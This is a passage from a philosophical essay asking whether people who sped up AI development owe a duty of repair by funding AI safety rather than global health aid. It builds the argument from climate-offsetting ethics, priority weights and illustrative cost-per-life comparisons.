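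Mintz-Woo (2024), in *Carbon Offsets and Concerns About Shifting Harms*, thinks that not knowing whom you will harm is a poor defence, because if nobody can identify the victim, nobody can compensate her, which makes the injustice worse. This is a good objection to the view that someone who offsets a harm owes nothing more. But Barry and Cullity's claim is only about risk, and for an AI catastrophe that would kill everyone, reducing the risk is the only repair available.

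Timing also matters, because offsets usually take effect later than emissions. Barry and Cullity consider someone who offsets 75 years of emissions with an average delay of one year. Since the gas would otherwise stay in the air for over a thousand years, offsetting cuts the expected harm from a lifetime of emissions from about six months of life to about four hours. Baras, in *Carbon Offsetting*, worries more about delay, because if many people offset late, the climate will change faster and everyone will have less time to adapt. With AI, a delay may do no harm if the repair takes effect before dangerous models exist, but repair after extinction is worthless.

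Barry and Cullity admit that they haven't answered the question "Why aren't you doing more good?" They do argue that if you can make an activity safe, you can't normally leave it dangerous and defend yourself by saying you spent the money on helping other people. A builder who digs a trench across a pavement has to fence it off, even if spending the money on mosquito nets would do more good. The builder could also have chosen not to dig the trench and spent the savings on nets, but Ruth no longer has that option.

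### Protecting only some of the people at risk

In *Why I Should Still Offset Rather Than Do More Good* (2022), Kritika Maheshwari defends offsetting our emissions even when this protects only some of the people they put at risk. She distinguishes a general duty not to put people at risk from the specific duties we owe to each of them. An offset that protects some of these people fulfils the specific duties owed to them, but not those owed to the others. She concludes that we have a stronger reason to offset than to give to a more effective charity.

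Her argument shows that offsetting can count as more than an ordinary good deed even if it doesn't protect every victim. It is less clear that the reason to offset is stronger than the reason to do more good. If an offset spares a few strangers a tiny risk that you imposed on them, you have done something you owed them, but it is hard to believe that this matters more than saving a child's life. The argument works better when the offset protects most of the people at risk from something serious.

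### Jennifer and her wealthy neighbours

Berkey argues in *Offsetting Risks to the Unjustly Advantaged* that doing more good can take priority over repair even when you could protect exactly the people you wronged. In his example, Jennifer goes for aimless drives to clear her head. Her car gives off a gas that slightly increases the risk of cancer for anyone within a quarter mile. To avoid crowds, she has driven five times in the past year through a wealthy neighbourhood with a few dozen houses, and has raised each resident's risk by about a hundredth of one percent.

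With $1,000, Jennifer could remove as much gas from the neighbourhood as she released, clean the air in a poor neighbourhood, or donate to a malaria charity. Berkey thinks she wronged the residents and should apologise to them, but that she has a stronger reason to spend the money elsewhere. The residents are still much better off than they would be in a just society, which he thinks weakens their claim to the money. He doubts they could fairly complain if Jennifer cleaned the air in a poor area where cancer was 25 times as common.

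The victims' wealth may not be what makes the difference. If 100 people live in the neighbourhood, Jennifer's drives caused 0.01 expected cancers, so cleaning up after her costs $100,000 for each cancer it prevents. The same $100,000 spent on nets would save about 18 lives. Many people would want her to buy the nets even if her victims had ordinary incomes. But if the nets would do only slightly more good, it seems much more reasonable for victims with ordinary incomes to insist that she clean up first, and wealthy victims might reasonably insist on it too.

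### Applying the objections to AI

The argument that people who sped up AI should therefore fix AI is no better than the argument that people who polluted the atmosphere should therefore fix the atmosphere. Stefánsson's objection applies to Ruth only if funding AI safety would protect people other than those she put at risk.

If the catastrophe would kill everyone, repair would protect the same people who were put at risk. Nobody could gain at someone else's expense, because either everyone would die from it or no one would. If Ruth brought powerful AI forward by a month, she added about 0.08 percentage points to everyone's chance of dying, on the earlier assumption. If she then pays for work that lowers everyone's chance by the same amount, each person's chance returns to what it was. Her position is then close to that of the driver who pays a neighbour to stay at home, and the "different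 people" objection is much weaker.

Part of the objection still holds. Suppose Ruth spends her money on preventing a different kind of AI disaster, and the catastrophe happens because the world needed another month to prepare. She would have helped to kill everyone, even though she had removed as much risk as she added. So she has some reason to fund work that reduces the particular danger she increased. If her company's main effect was to shorten the time available to prepare, a campaign for a slowdown might be closer to what she owes than research into a danger the company did nothing to create.

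The extra weight also doesn't apply to everyone's lives. Broome describes Sarah, who will be alive in 150 years and will suffer from climate change. If we had cut our emissions, people would have met different partners or had children at different times, and Sarah would never have existed. She therefore can't complain that we denied her a better life. A chatbot with a billion users probably affects many births too, so some young children may exist only because of it. By Broome's reasoning, Ruth did those children no injustice by speeding AI up. This reasoning doesn't apply to most of today's eight billion people, who were born before chatbots became popular.

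Sarah's case matters more for people who would be born after a catastrophe was averted. Some donors care about AI safety mainly because extinction would prevent a vast number of future lives. But if those people never exist, they have no rights that Ruth could have violated. Their possible lives may be an excellent reason to fund AI safety, but that reason is about doing good rather than repair, and it applies to Daniel as much as to Ruth.

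Stefánsson's objection still fully applies when the harm falls unevenly, as when a call-centre worker in Manila loses her job to AI. If Ruth can't reach the people who lost out, funding AI safety won't repay them, and funding bed nets may do more good.

Berkey's objection is weaker for AI too. Most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no unjust advantage, and they include the families who need nets. Jennifer would have to spend her money on the wealthy alone, but preventing human extinction for the poor also prevents it for the rich. So Ruth's repair wouldn't take money from the poor to protect only the rich, although less of the money would reach the poor than if she bought nets.

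The amount of good still matters, and so do the wishes of the people at risk. Abel can ask you to mend his car instead of his window, and a mother whose child might die of malaria this year might well ask Ruth for a bed net instead of a slightly safer future. If she did, giving her one could be the best way to make amends to her. But she can speak only for her own family, so she can't release Ruth from what she owes everyone else.

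### The view that the past gives no extra reason

A consequentialist, who judges actions only by their results, may say that donors are wrong to start by asking what repair they owe. The EA Forum post *Ethical offsetting is antithetical to EA* argues that donors should think about the people who are suffering, not about themselves. Much of the world's suffering has no human cause, so donors who concentrate on repairing their own harms are likely to overlook it. A child who dies of malaria loses as much as a child who dies because of AI, regardless of who funded what.

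The post also argues that people choose arbitrarily what counts as an offset. Someone who buys milk from a badly treated cow could help that cow, cows in general, all farmed animals, or whoever needs help most. The post accepts that carbon dioxide is an easier case, because one molecule is much like another. Extinction risk is an easier case for a similar reason, since the same people bear it whichever company adds to it.

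One reply to the post was that offsetting need not compete with effective giving. Someone who gives 10% of their income to the best charities can spend the rest as they like, and may prefer offsets to a new bike. Ruth could likewise pay for repair with money she would otherwise have spent on herself, without giving any less for bed nets. This seems the fairest way to start, since the debt is hers, and a founder who owns a yacht could pay for repair without giving less to the poor. But a strict consequentialist would want the yacht money to go to nets too, and a contributor who already gives away everything she can spare still has to choose between repair and nets.

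The best answer to the consequentialist is that Ruth's part in the danger isn't over. Suppose you fill a sugar bowl with rat poison by mistake, and a guest is about to put some in his tea. You could instead make a phone call that would save a stranger from an unrelated accident, but you don't have time to do both. If you make the call, you will have killed your guest. If you stop him, you will only have failed to save the stranger. Most people would think you should stop him. Your reason to stop him is the same reason you always had not to poison him, and you will have it until he drinks.

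If Ruth's company sped up AI and this causes a catastrophe, she will have helped to kill people. Donating now could prevent that, so she isn't just trying to feel better about the past. Anyone who thinks a surgeon must not kill one visitor to save five patients already accepts that it matters who does the killing. It would be odd if that stopped mattering to Ruth after she had created the danger but before it had killed anyone.

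A consistent consequentialist can reply that your guest and the stranger have the same amount to lose, so you may as well toss a coin. This position is coherent, but the same reasoning supports the surgeon's killing whenever it would stay secret and have no other bad effects. Some consequentialists avoid this by judging rules instead of single acts. Elson thinks that act-consequentialism would not recommend offsetting, but that the best set of rules would plausibly tell people to "repair whatever expected damage you do".

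Lawford-Smith points out that consequentialists could also build Broome's view into their own, by counting it as worse for someone to emit without offsetting than for the same emissions to come from somebody else. A consequentialist who treated Ruth's part in AI risk this way would give repair extra weight, and would disagree with Broome only about how much.

It is harder to say how much of Ruth's donation the sugar-bowl argument covers. Suppose the total chance of a catastrophe is 10%, of which Ruth added 0.08 percentage points. If a catastrophe comes, the chance that it would not have happened without her is about 1 in 125. So a grant that lowers the whole risk mostly prevents deaths that other people would have caused. If only 1/125 of its benefit counted as repair, giving that part ten times the weight would make the grant only about 7% more valuable to her.

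That is probably the wrong way to count. Broome says that warming is the same whichever molecules cause it, so removing any tonne of carbon dioxide is as good as removing your own. The people at risk from AI should likewise care how much danger they are in, not which company it came from. Any reduction in their risk that Ruth brings about counts as repair until it equals the amount she added. After that she owes no more repair, and her gifts have no more weight than Daniel's.

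### Three views of how strong the duty is

Suppose Ruth's money would do at least as much good spent on nets as on AI safety. Whether she should still fund AI safety first depends on how much repair counts. The table compares three views. The middle one uses an example priority weight of three, so a unit of good counts three times as much for Ruth when it repairs a risk she helped to create.

| How much more good nets would do | If repair always comes first | If repair has a weight of three | If repair only breaks ties |
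|---|---|---|---|
| No more | AI safety | AI safety | AI safety |
| Twice as much | AI safety | AI safety | Nets |
| Ten times as much | AI safety | Nets | Nets |
| A thousand times as much | AI safety | Nets | Nets |

Very few people could believe that repair always comes first. If it did, the leaf-burner would have to save one person from the fire they started while two hundred died in another. Even Broome makes exceptions. The surgeon's case doesn't support this view either. It shows only that you may not kill one person to save five, and Ruth wouldn't be killing anyone by choosing AI safety or nets, only deciding whom to protect.

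Lawford-Smith argues that duties of justice also conflict with each other. People in rich countries buy phones with minerals from war zones, clothes from sweatshops and food from farms that treat animals cruelly. To avoid all of this, they might have to give up their jobs and many of their friendships. She concludes that people can't have a duty to do no injustice, only at most a duty to minimise it. If Ruth has also contributed to poverty abroad, some of what she spends on nets might be repair too, and a rule that puts repair first wouldn't settle which repair she should make.

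Lawford-Smith notes that many philosophers think justice can demand bigger sacrifices than goodness, a more moderate idea that can sound like the same view. If you have assaulted someone, you have to give up more to help them than you would for a stranger suffering just as badly. But that is about how much of your own money and comfort you must give up. It doesn't follow that you may let other people die to repair the harm you did. A contributor may therefore have to give away far more than Daniel does without having much reason to choose a different cause.

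The view that repair only breaks ties has the opposite problem. Mintz-Woo suggests that moving a harm from one person to another might be wrong enough to break a tie but not to decide a case alone, and someone could say the same about repair. But suppose each burning shed holds one person, and the one the leaf-burner didn't set on fire also holds a dog. On this view, the leaf-burner should leave the person they endangered and go to the other shed, because of the dog. That seems to give far too little weight to having started the fire. Still, even a tie-breaker could matter to a donor whose estimates for AI safety are so rough that she can't tell whether it does more good than nets.

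Giving repair extra weight is the most plausible of the three, because it explains why the leaf-burner should ignore the dog but not two hundred people. It also fits the cases from climate ethics. Stefánsson's malaria charity does at least about ten times as much good as offsetting, and on the figures above, Jennifer's nets do about 18 times as much good as cleaning up after her. Someone who gave repair three or five times the usual weight could agree with both Stefánsson and Berkey about what to do, and still think that Ruth should fund AI safety when nets would do twice as much good.

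None of these writers gives a number, and the right weight may depend on the case. A founder who recklessly ignored the danger may owe more urgent repair than one who made an honest mistake. Ruth's doubt about whether she owes anything also lowers the weight. If the chance that she owes repair is 30%, a weight of three falls to 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6.

If funding nets takes priority, Ruth still owes repair, just as Jennifer still owes her neighbours an apology. Ruth should keep looking for ways to reduce the danger, in case a good grant appears or she has more money. But unlike Jennifer, she can't assume that the people she owes will still be alive when she is ready to act.

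## How far the duty can move a ranking of causes

If repair deserves extra weight, Ruth and Daniel may still end up funding the same things. Let *a* be the number of expected deaths that a dollar of global aid averts, *s* the number that a dollar of AI safety funding averts, and *w* the priority weight. Daniel compares *a* with *s*. Ruth compares *a* with *w* × *s*, because a death counts *w* times for her when she averts it by reducing a risk she helped to create. They should choose differently only if

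*s* < *a* < *w* × *s*

Outside that range, they should fund the same cause. When that cause is AI safety, Ruth will fulfil her duty of repair without needing a special reason to fund it.

For example, suppose aid saves a life for $5,000 and repair has a weight of three. The duty then changes Ruth's choice only if averting one expected death through AI safety costs between $5,000 and $15,000.

The condition doesn't depend on how much Ruth sped up AI. It is the same for someone who brought powerful AI forward by a minute as for someone who brought it forward by a year. The amount affects only how long the extra weight lasts, because the weight ends once the contributor has made the repair they owe.

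### How much a contributor owes

A simple formula for the remedial debt, measured in expected deaths, is:

remedial debt = causal share × added risk × number of people exposed

Suppose, purely for illustration, that the race to build AI raised the chance of a catastrophe that kills all eight billion people by one percentage point, and that Ruth is responsible for a thousandth of that increase. Her debt is 0.001 × 0.01 × 8 billion, or 80,000 expected deaths. If averting one expected death through AI safety costs $10,000, full repair costs $800 million. The same money would save 160,000 people if spent on aid at $5,000 per life, so Ruth should put repair first only if averting a death as repair counts more than twice as much as saving a life through aid.

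With $10 million, she can avert 1,000 of the 80,000 expected deaths for which she owes repair. If the weight on repair is more than two, all of her money should go to AI safety, and she would still owe repair for the other 79,000.

An engineer with a share of one in a million owes repair for 80 expected deaths, which would cost $800,000. The same money given to aid would save 160 people, so the weight again has to be more than two. But if the engineer's stock turns out to be worth $10 million, repair takes only the first $800,000. After that, a dollar for AI safety counts no more for the engineer than for Daniel, and the ordinary ranking returns. The other $9.2 million should go to aid, where it would save 1,840 people.

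The table adds two cases that use the earlier assumption of one percentage point of risk for each lost year.

| Contribution | Debt in expected deaths | Cost of repair at $10,000 each | Lives aid would save at $5,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A millionth of a one-point rise in risk | 80 | $800,000 | 160 |
| A thousandth of a one-point rise | 80,000 | $800 million | 160,000 |
| Bringing powerful AI forward by three days | 660,000 | $6.6 billion | 1.3 million |
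| Bringing it forward by a month | 6.7 million | $67 billion | 13 million |

The model breaks down at the larger figures. According to GiveWell, malaria kills about 600,000 people a year, so even if nets prevented every death, saving 13 million people would take more than 20 years. Nobody knows how to spend $67 billion on AI safety at today's prices. For debts of that size, the formula mainly shows that the contributor will never finish paying.

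### Doubts about the debt

Ruth's doubt about whether she owes repair can decide what she should fund. If she thinks there is a 30% chance that she owes it, a weight of four falls to 0.3 × 4 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.9. That is just under the 2 needed to match aid, which does twice as much good in the example above, so she should buy nets.

Ruth's choice changes only if the chance that she owes repair is greater than (*a*/*s* − 1) ÷ (*w* − 1), which here is one third. She is close enough to that threshold that a little more evidence could change where $10 million goes, so it might be worth paying someone independent to study how her company affected its rivals' speed.

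Ruth's choice is harder if her company may have made AI safer. Suppose the company is equally likely to have added 80,000 expected deaths or prevented 80,000, so that on average it added none. If Ruth should judge herself by the risk she could have expected to create, as Barry and Cullity judge people who emit and offset, she owes nothing.

But if the debt depends on what her company actually did, there is a 50% chance that she owes a great deal. With a weight of four in that case, the average weight is 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = 2.5, and she should fund AI safety. If her company made people safer, the weight is one rather than a negative number, because having made people safer in the past doesn't make their lives matter less to her now.

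These two ways of handling the same doubt give opposite answers. Mel's duty to warn his neighbour about the brakes supports the second, since he couldn't have known they were faulty when he lent the car. People who think we owe repair only for risks we could have foreseen will prefer the first.

### Future generations

The model has so far counted only people who are alive now. Suppose a donor thinks that for each present person whom extinction would kill, the loss of future lives is *f* times as bad as that person's death. A dollar for AI safety is then worth *s* × (1 + *f*) to Daniel. It is worth *s* × (*w* + *f*) to Ruth, because the extra weight applies only to people who already exist. The duty changes her choice only if

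*s* × (1 + *f*) < *a* < *s* × (*w* + *f*)

If *f* is nine and the weight is three, nets would have to avert between 10 and 12 times as many present deaths per dollar as AI safety for the duty to change the ranking. If nets avert a death for $5,000, AI safety would have to cost between $50,000 and $60,000 per present death averted. If it costs $10,000, Ruth and Daniel should both fund AI safety.

So the more a donor cares about future generations, the less Ruth's history matters. This version leaves out the descendants of the children nets save. Counting them would strengthen the case for aid a little, but it would make little difference to someone who expects humanity to last for millions of years.

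### What aid costs now

GiveWell's estimates of $3,500 to $5,500 per life are averages for money it directed between 2022 and 2024. Its *Metrics Report 2025* covers a more recent year, in which it directed $427 million and expected to save about 86,000 lives, or about $5,000 per life. The true cost per life was probably somewhat lower, because the $427 million includes grants whose main purpose wasn't to prevent deaths, while the count of lives leaves those grants out.

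Averages can mislead a donor who is deciding where to put the next dollar. In 2025, GiveWell estimated that its grants did, on average, 16 times as much good per dollar as its benchmark, though it would generally consider grants above eight times. If Ruth had moved $10 million from GiveWell to AI safety that year, GiveWell would probably have dropped some of its weakest grants. Grants near the threshold did about half as much good per dollar as the average.

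Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) reports that GiveWell has since lowered that threshold from eight times the benchmark to six. If the last life saved cost $5,500 at the old threshold, it would cost about $7,300 at the new one. Coefficient Giving also halved its own bar for health grants and will now pay $100 for a year of healthy life instead of $50. For a child who gains 57 years, that is $5,700.

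The model also counts all deaths equally, although malaria charities mostly save small children. If the average person alive today has 40 years left, counting years of life instead of deaths would make nets look about 40% better. $5,500 is a reasonable price for aid in the comparisons below, but it could easily be a few thousand dollars too high or too low.

### What AI safety costs

Nobody can give a comparably solid price for AI safety. In the discussion *Is there an AI safety GiveWell?*, people who work on these grants explained why. GiveWell can rely on trials that took years to run, whereas a line of AI research can go in and out of fashion before a trial would finish. An election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one political party. A model of how a grant reduces the risk relies on made-up numbers, and changing them changes the answer completely.

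A few people have still tried to estimate the cost of saving a life by reducing the risk from AI. Eli Lifland's *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people*, written before FTX collapsed, starts with an old estimate from the careers advisers 80,000 Hours that another $100 million a year would reduce that risk by 1%. Lifland assumes that the spending lasts for 30 years, that the total risk is 10%, and that the risk falls by 1% of that 10%, or 0.1 percentage points. The cost is then $3 billion ÷ (8 billion × 0.1 × 0.01), or $375 per life. Lifland is, if anything, more pessimistic than 80,000 Hours about how much the money would achieve.

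*Introducing Impact List* describes a more recent attempt, a website that ranks 73 rich philanthropists by how many lives their donations save. The website puts the price of saving a life through AI safety at about $137, counting effects over the next 100 years. Language models did most of the research for its estimates, and its creator says that readers can't see the instructions the models were given. The website also uses average prices and doesn't estimate what an additional dollar would do.

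Impact List counts donations that make AI more capable as causing deaths, but it leaves out everything people do apart from donating. Ruth could therefore appear on it as someone who has saved thousands of people, with nothing deducted for the company she founded.

Another approach is to estimate what one more researcher achieves. *Microdooms averted by working on AI safety* defines a microdoom as a one-in-a-million chance of existential catastrophe, which corresponds to about 8,000 present lives. Saving that many people through GiveWell's charities would cost $40 million. In the paper's simplest model, increasing the number of people working on AI safety from 350 to 10,000 cuts the risk by ten percentage points, so each extra career averts about ten microdooms. If a career costs donors $10 million, the price is $125 per life. That result depends almost entirely on the ten-percentage-point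 reduction, which is an assumption.

If any of these figures were right, the duty of repair would make no difference, because Daniel should fund AI safety too. Even a small chance that they are right can seem enough reason to fund it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that Lifland's price is correct and a 90% chance that the money achieves nothing. The average price is then $375 ÷ 0.1, or $3,750, which is still lower than the price for nets.

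But safety money can do harm by speeding AI up. If there is also a 5% chance that the money does as much harm as Lifland expects it to do good, the average price doubles to $7,500. Daniel should then buy nets, while Ruth should still fund AI safety if repair has a weight of three. Whether Ruth's past changes what she should fund therefore depends on a 5% chance that nobody can measure.

In 2011, while working at GiveWell and six years before joining OpenAI's board, Holden Karnofsky gave a more general reason to distrust such figures. He argued that donors should combine a rough calculation with what they already believed about how hard it is to do good, and that the rougher the calculation, the less it should change their views. In his experience, the more GiveWell studied an estimate, the more unwarranted optimism it found.

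Suppose Ruth would have guessed $50,000 per life before seeing any calculation, and trusts that guess twice as much as Lifland's $375. One crude way to combine the two figures is to average them on a logarithmic scale, giving her guess two thirds of the weight. The result is about $9,800, which is close to the $10,000 in the first example, but only because of her initial guess. If she had started from $5,000, she would have ended up at about $2,100 and still funded AI safety.

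The economist Charles Jones is often cited as showing that the world should spend much more on AI safety. His paper *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025) recommends spending at least 1% of GDP in most cases, even though it gives no value to future generations. Gilson (2026) reports that the best amount averaged slightly more than 8% of American GDP over ten million simulations, but was zero in about a third of them.

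In his main case, Jones assumes a 1% risk of extinction, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a year's GDP achieves half of that reduction, lowering the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. American GDP is about $31 trillion, so even if the spending protected all eight billion people, it would cost about $1.55 million per life. In his formula, the first dollars spent are only about 40% more effective than this average.

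Jones can recommend such spending because American agencies value a life at about $10 million when they write safety rules. A project that saves a life for $1.55 million costs far less than that, but nets would save about 280 times as many people for the same money. His model is about what a rich country should pay to protect itself, so a donor could agree with all of it and still give to a malaria charity. The model also doesn't show that AI safety is this expensive, because Jones assumed how well the money would work, trying values from useless to almost perfectly effective.

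The table shows how much weight Ruth would have to give repair to choose AI safety over nets at $5,500 per life. The third and fourth rows use a guess by a commenter on Lifland's post that later donations would do 10 to 100 times less good than the first billion dollars.

| Basis for the price | Cost per expected death averted | Weight repair would need |
|---|---|---|
| Impact List | $137 | None, since AI safety already wins |
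| Lifland | $375 | None |
| Lifland, with returns 10 times lower | $3,750 | None |
| Lifland, with returns 100 times lower | $37,500 | About 7 |
| Jones's main case, if it protected the whole world | $1.55 million | About 280 |

The highest price is more than 11,000 times the lowest. A weight of three changes Ruth's choice only if the price is between $5,500 and $16,500, which is about 12% of that range on a logarithmic scale. That 12% is not the probability that the duty changes her choice, because the prices are not equally believable. But because the share is small, a contributor who hasn't thought hard about the price can't assume that the duty decides which cause to fund.

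### What happens as more money arrives

Progress in AI safety is also likely to become more expensive. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* says that its commitments to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field rose from $168 million in 2024 to $351 million in 2025, and that it expects more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August alone. The first donors to a field can fund its best projects, which leaves later donors to choose from the rest.

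A common assumption is that each doubling of a field's budget buys the same reduction in risk. The cost of averting one more death then rises in proportion to the budget. If that cost is $2,000 when donors spend $1 billion a year, it reaches $5,500, the cost of averting a death with nets, when they spend $2.75 billion, and three times that when they spend $8.25 billion.

| Yearly spending on AI safety | What Daniel should fund | What Ruth should fund, with a weight of three |
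|---|---|---|
| Under $2.75 billion | AI safety | AI safety |
| $2.75 billion to $8.25 billion | Nets | AI safety |
| Over $8.25 billion | Nets | Nets |

If Anthropic's founders gave a tenth of their pledges to AI safety over four years, that alone would add about $2.8 billion a year. On these assumptions, the duty of repair would not change anyone's choice today, but it might change Ruth's quite soon. If enough other people then gave, it would no longer change her choice.

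Returns may fall more slowly than this. Between 2024 and 2025, Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety grants grew from $40 million to more than $140 million, and its staff thought the good done per dollar stayed about the same. It had enough projects worth funding but too few people to assess them. Some of this work also has no other source of money. In Smith's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Alexander Berger says that the research infrastructure at Redwood, an AI safety group, clearly would not exist without donors, and that government institutes have struggled to keep staff.

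Saving a life through aid is also getting more expensive, partly because of the same fortunes. Coefficient Giving expects much more money for global health in the coming years, but says this depends on the value of "some extremely volatile assets". *Coefficient Giving just gave GiveWell $1 billion* notes that the gift is roughly as large as everything GiveWell expects to grant in 2026. If the cost of saving a life doubles in both causes, their ranking stays the same.

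Aid can probably absorb the money better, though. Coefficient Giving thinks that GiveWell's returns fall more slowly than those of its own health grants, partly because it is easier to expand the delivery of medicine and nets than research or advocacy. AI safety is mostly research and advocacy. But aid has limits too, and *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* doubts that GiveWell or Coefficient Giving could make five times as many grants within two years.

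Contributors have a reason to pay early if they expect other donations to grow. Jeff Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) describes a hypothetical charity that expects $1 million from other people this year and $10 million next year. An extra $100,000 would make up about 9% of its budget this year but only 1% next year. Charities also need time to hire before they can use large gifts well.

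A contributor who waits may owe more money, whereas an ordinary donor who waits just does less good. The contributor's debt is measured in expected deaths rather than dollars, so if the cost of averting one death rises from $10,000 to $30,000, the engineer who owed $800,000 now owes $2.4 million.

Waiting could also give the engineer an excuse not to pay for repair. Once repair costs $30,000 per life saved, aid at $5,000 per life does six times as much good, so the engineer should buy nets even if a life saved through repair counts three times as much. But it would be odd if people could escape a debt by waiting until repair became too expensive. An engineer who could have paid earlier and chose not to has a good reason to make up the difference with money that would not otherwise go to nets.

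### Whose spending pays for it

The comparison so far rests on the assumption that every dollar given to AI safety is a dollar less for aid. Broome and Stefánsson make the same assumption about money spent on carbon offsets, but Stefánsson also calculates that an average American could offset a lifetime's emissions for about 20 cents a day. At that price, few people would need to give less to a malaria charity.

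Someone who gives 10% of their income to charity and reverses into a neighbour's car would normally pay for the damage by putting off a holiday rather than cancelling a donation, because the charity had no part in the accident. If Ruth likewise starts with her own spending money, her charity budget can follow the same ranking as Daniel's.

In that case, the duty changes how much Ruth gives away but not how she ranks causes. She only has to accept that repair matters more than a second house, and doesn't have to show that it is worth two or three times as much as other good deeds.

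Ruth could buy nets with the money for her second house, just as Daniel could with the money for his. Most people think that donors who have given generously may keep some money for themselves, even though it could save lives. If Ruth may keep $5 million for her own use, a debt is a good reason for her to keep less, and paying it from that money takes no nets away from people who were going to get them.

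The amount people give to charity isn't fixed, either. Kaufman usually gives half his income, and considered giving from his savings too when he thought donations would soon do less good. A contributor who thinks repair will soon cost more could do the same.

Whether personal money is enough for repair depends on the cost of averting a death. Each Anthropic founder's unpledged shares were worth about $4 billion at the offer price. If one founder brought powerful AI forward by a month, that added 6.7 million expected deaths on the earlier assumption. At Lifland's $375 per death averted, repair would cost $2.5 billion, which the founder could pay from unpledged shares. At $10,000 per death, it would cost $67 billion, more than any founder could pay alone, even by giving up everything.

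An engineer who owes $800,000 could pay $40,000 a year for 20 years, a serious sacrifice but possible on a high salary. If powerful AI arrives before then, much of the repair might come too late, so selling shares and paying at once would be better. For an engineer who already gives as much as they can afford, which causes to fund still depends on the ranking condition.

Foundations are in the same position. Coefficient Giving has no personal spending to cut. If it owes repair for the OpenAI grant, any money it moves to AI safety has to come from some other grant, unless Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna pay for the repair with money they had planned to keep.
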